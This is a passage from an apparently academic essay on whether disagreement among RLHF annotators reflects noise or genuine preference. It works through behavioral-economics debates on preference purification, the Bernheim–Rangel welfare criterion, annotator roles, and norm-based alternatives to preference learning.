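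The nearest equivalent for annotators is to ask them. If an annotator says she clicked the wrong button, most people would believe her, probably rightly. Reports about harder cases are less stable. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky asked people how to choose rationally between certain gambles. People disagreed, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. A developer who relied on these people to identify their own mistakes would have got different answers before and after they heard the argument.

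### The economists' dispute over true preferences

Economists ran into a version of this problem when they tried to judge which policies make people better off. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler gave some students a coffee mug each and asked how much money they would accept to give it back. They asked other students to choose between receiving a mug and receiving various amounts of money. Both groups faced the same options, to leave with a mug or with cash, but the median value was $7.12 for the students who already had a mug and $3.12 for the others. Already having a mug doesn't seem like a good reason to value it more than twice as highly. But as Infante and colleagues point out, this doesn't settle whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

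Many behavioral economists respond by trying to reconstruct the preferences a person would have acted on if she had reasoned without mistakes. Infante and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Hausman in calling this *preference purification*. They discuss a proposal by Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker for a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient. The patient once answered a survey about medical risks, but her answers conflict with expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk. Bleichrodt and colleagues blame the conflict on imperfect measurement. They fit a model that includes psychological biases, set the biases to zero, and use what remains to choose the treatment. This is very close to the noise reading, except that the errors are systematic. The method may well be reasonable, since the doctor has to do something, but that doesn't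 show that the patient had consistent preferences.

Infante and colleagues think purification relies on a picture of a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Economists describe the shell in detail, but they don't explain how the agent inside arrives at its preferences or why those preferences should be coherent. Infante and colleagues give the example of Joe, whose choice of dessert in a cafeteria depends on which one is most prominent on the counter. They ask whether a cream cake's position would still affect SuperReasoner, who is just like Joe except that he has Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control, a computer's memory and all available information.

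Removing errors of reasoning may not leave a single consistent preference behind. SuperReasoner, who makes no such errors, would know exactly how much sugar a cake contained. But if he liked both cake and being healthy, that knowledge wouldn't settle how much each should count, and his choice could still depend on which one he was attending to. So the fact that a choice depends on context doesn't show that the person reasoned badly. The argument is weaker when there is an independent standard for the right choice. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more than she has to for identical electricity has probably made a mistake.

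Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without hidden preferences altogether. They distinguish the options from *ancillary conditions*, which are features of the situation that may affect a choice but that a policymaker treats as irrelevant to its value, such as the order of a list. An option x is then better than y only if

the person never chooses y when x is available, under any ancillary condition

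When a person sometimes chooses one option and sometimes the other, the criterion does not rank them. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any criterion that ranks more pairs must sometimes overrule a choice the person made.

They also prove that the criterion never produces a cycle if the data include choices from every finite menu. Suppose the annotator makes her usual choices about the deposit, A over B, B over C, and C over A, and then chooses A when she sees all three. C no longer counts as better than A, because she has now chosen A with C available. The criterion ranks A above B and B above C, does not rank A against C, and makes A the best choice from the full menu. Most reward models learn from pairs alone, and in that case the proof doesn't apply and her cycle remains.

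When each ancillary condition gives a person a different but consistent utility function, and every menu can occur under every condition, the criterion ranks one option above another exactly when all of those functions do. It therefore avoids the problems of averaging, since it needs no common unit or weights. But it would often leave a developer with no answer. If the wording of the question about the operation is an ancillary condition, the criterion can't rank the encouraging and cautious replies. It also doesn't use the frequency of choices, so if it were applied literally to raw labels, one stray click in a hundred would be enough to stop it from ranking two replies.

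Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow a policymaker to leave out some choices, such as those made when the person was confused or manipulated. Infante and colleagues regard this as a form of purification, and their criticism applies more strongly here than to the basic criterion because someone has to decide which choices to discard. That is easy if a person misread the question, but much harder if she read it correctly and its wording affected her.

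A later paper, *The Econ within or the Econ above* (an "Econ" is the perfectly rational chooser of economics textbooks), defends purification without assuming an inner agent. The defense appeals instead to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together. On this view, purified preferences needn't already exist inside her. This answers the psychological objection, but coherence alone rarely picks out one set of preferences. A student would be coherent whether she consistently valued the mug at $3.12 or at $7.12.

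### What makes an answer wrong

Whether an unusual answer is an error depends partly on what the developer is asking annotators to do. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles. Annotators may *extend* the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide *evidence* about a fact or about a community's views. Or they may have *authority* to decide, on the public's behalf, how the chatbot should behave. The table applies these roles to a case in which seven annotators choose one reply and three choose another.

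| Role of the annotators | What would make an answer wrong | How to treat the three dissenters |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | The designers would have answered differently | As errors, if the designers side with the majority |
| Evidence about a fact | The answer is false | Probably as errors, if annotators are usually right and answer independently |
| Evidence about a community's views | It misreports those views | As part of the result, since the spread of opinion is what the developer wants to measure |
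| Authority | There may be no correct answer apart from the decision itself | As the losing side of a vote, under whatever rule is fair |

The noise reading is most plausible when annotators provide evidence about a fact. If the question is whether a reply gives the right dose of a medicine, there is a correct answer, and an annotator who disagrees with the others has either made a mistake or noticed theirs. But the stable quantity behind the answers is a fact about medicine, which would exist even if none of the annotators had coherent values. So even if the model fits their answers well, we learn little about what they care about.

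The noise reading also makes sense when annotators stand in for designers. Coyne places InstructGPT in this category because Ouyang and colleagues said they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers. They also tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75 percent of the time. This selection should make the remaining annotators look more consistent with one another than the public would. The target is only as coherent as the designers, who may disagree among themselves or change their minds.

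When annotators have authority, a dissenting answer need not be an error. An annotator can still press the wrong button, but someone who sincerely wants a chatbot to refuse political questions is disagreeing with the majority, not misperceiving something the majority sees. The same applies when an annotator reverses her own answer. If she voted differently in March and in June, she may have changed her mind, whereas if she gave two different doses for the same patient, at least one was wrong.

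Coyne recommends separating these tasks. Developers might treat annotators as sources of evidence about medical facts, as a sample of the public on what is offensive, and as representatives on whether a chatbot should take political positions, while deciding its tone themselves. Current instructions often blur these roles. InstructGPT's labelers had to judge whether replies were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne thinks they could easily have been unsure whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own views. Two annotators who apply different standards are answering different questions, so neither answer is a noisy version of the other.

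### Whether preferences are the right target

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues question whether developers should try to recover preferences at all. They think people construct preferences from reasons and from more specific values, such as honesty or beauty. In their model, a person evaluates the options by several standards, tries to weigh those standards against one another, and then chooses. The weighing can fail when, for example, someone must choose between staying in a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and moving to a secure one without political freedom. She may be unable to say that either option is better, or that they are equally good. A utility function can't represent this, because it always makes one option better or the two equal.

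The three stages also suggest another interpretation of the annotator's cycle about the deposit. Her evaluations of accuracy and readability were stable and transitive, and the cycle arose only when she weighed one against the other. People may therefore have coherent standards without having a coherent overall ranking, and a single score per reply would hide this. A developer who wants something coherent to learn might do better to ask her about accuracy and readability separately.

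Someone would still have to decide how much each standard should count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, such as that of a good assistant, and that everyone affected should negotiate those norms. For a chatbot that answers legal questions, people might agree that accuracy comes first and that readability matters only between equally accurate replies. The chatbot would then have a rule to follow, even if the annotator kept choosing in cycles.

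This weakens the practical case for the fourth step, because a developer can have a coherent target without first showing that people have coherent values. But agreement on a general norm still leaves many cases open, such as whether a small legal inaccuracy matters if the accurate version would confuse most tenants, and judgments of those cases will vary. A negotiated norm gives people a standard to appeal to when they call one of those judgments a mistake. However, the norm may be vague or contested, and three groups with different priorities could produce a majority cycle over which norm to adopt.
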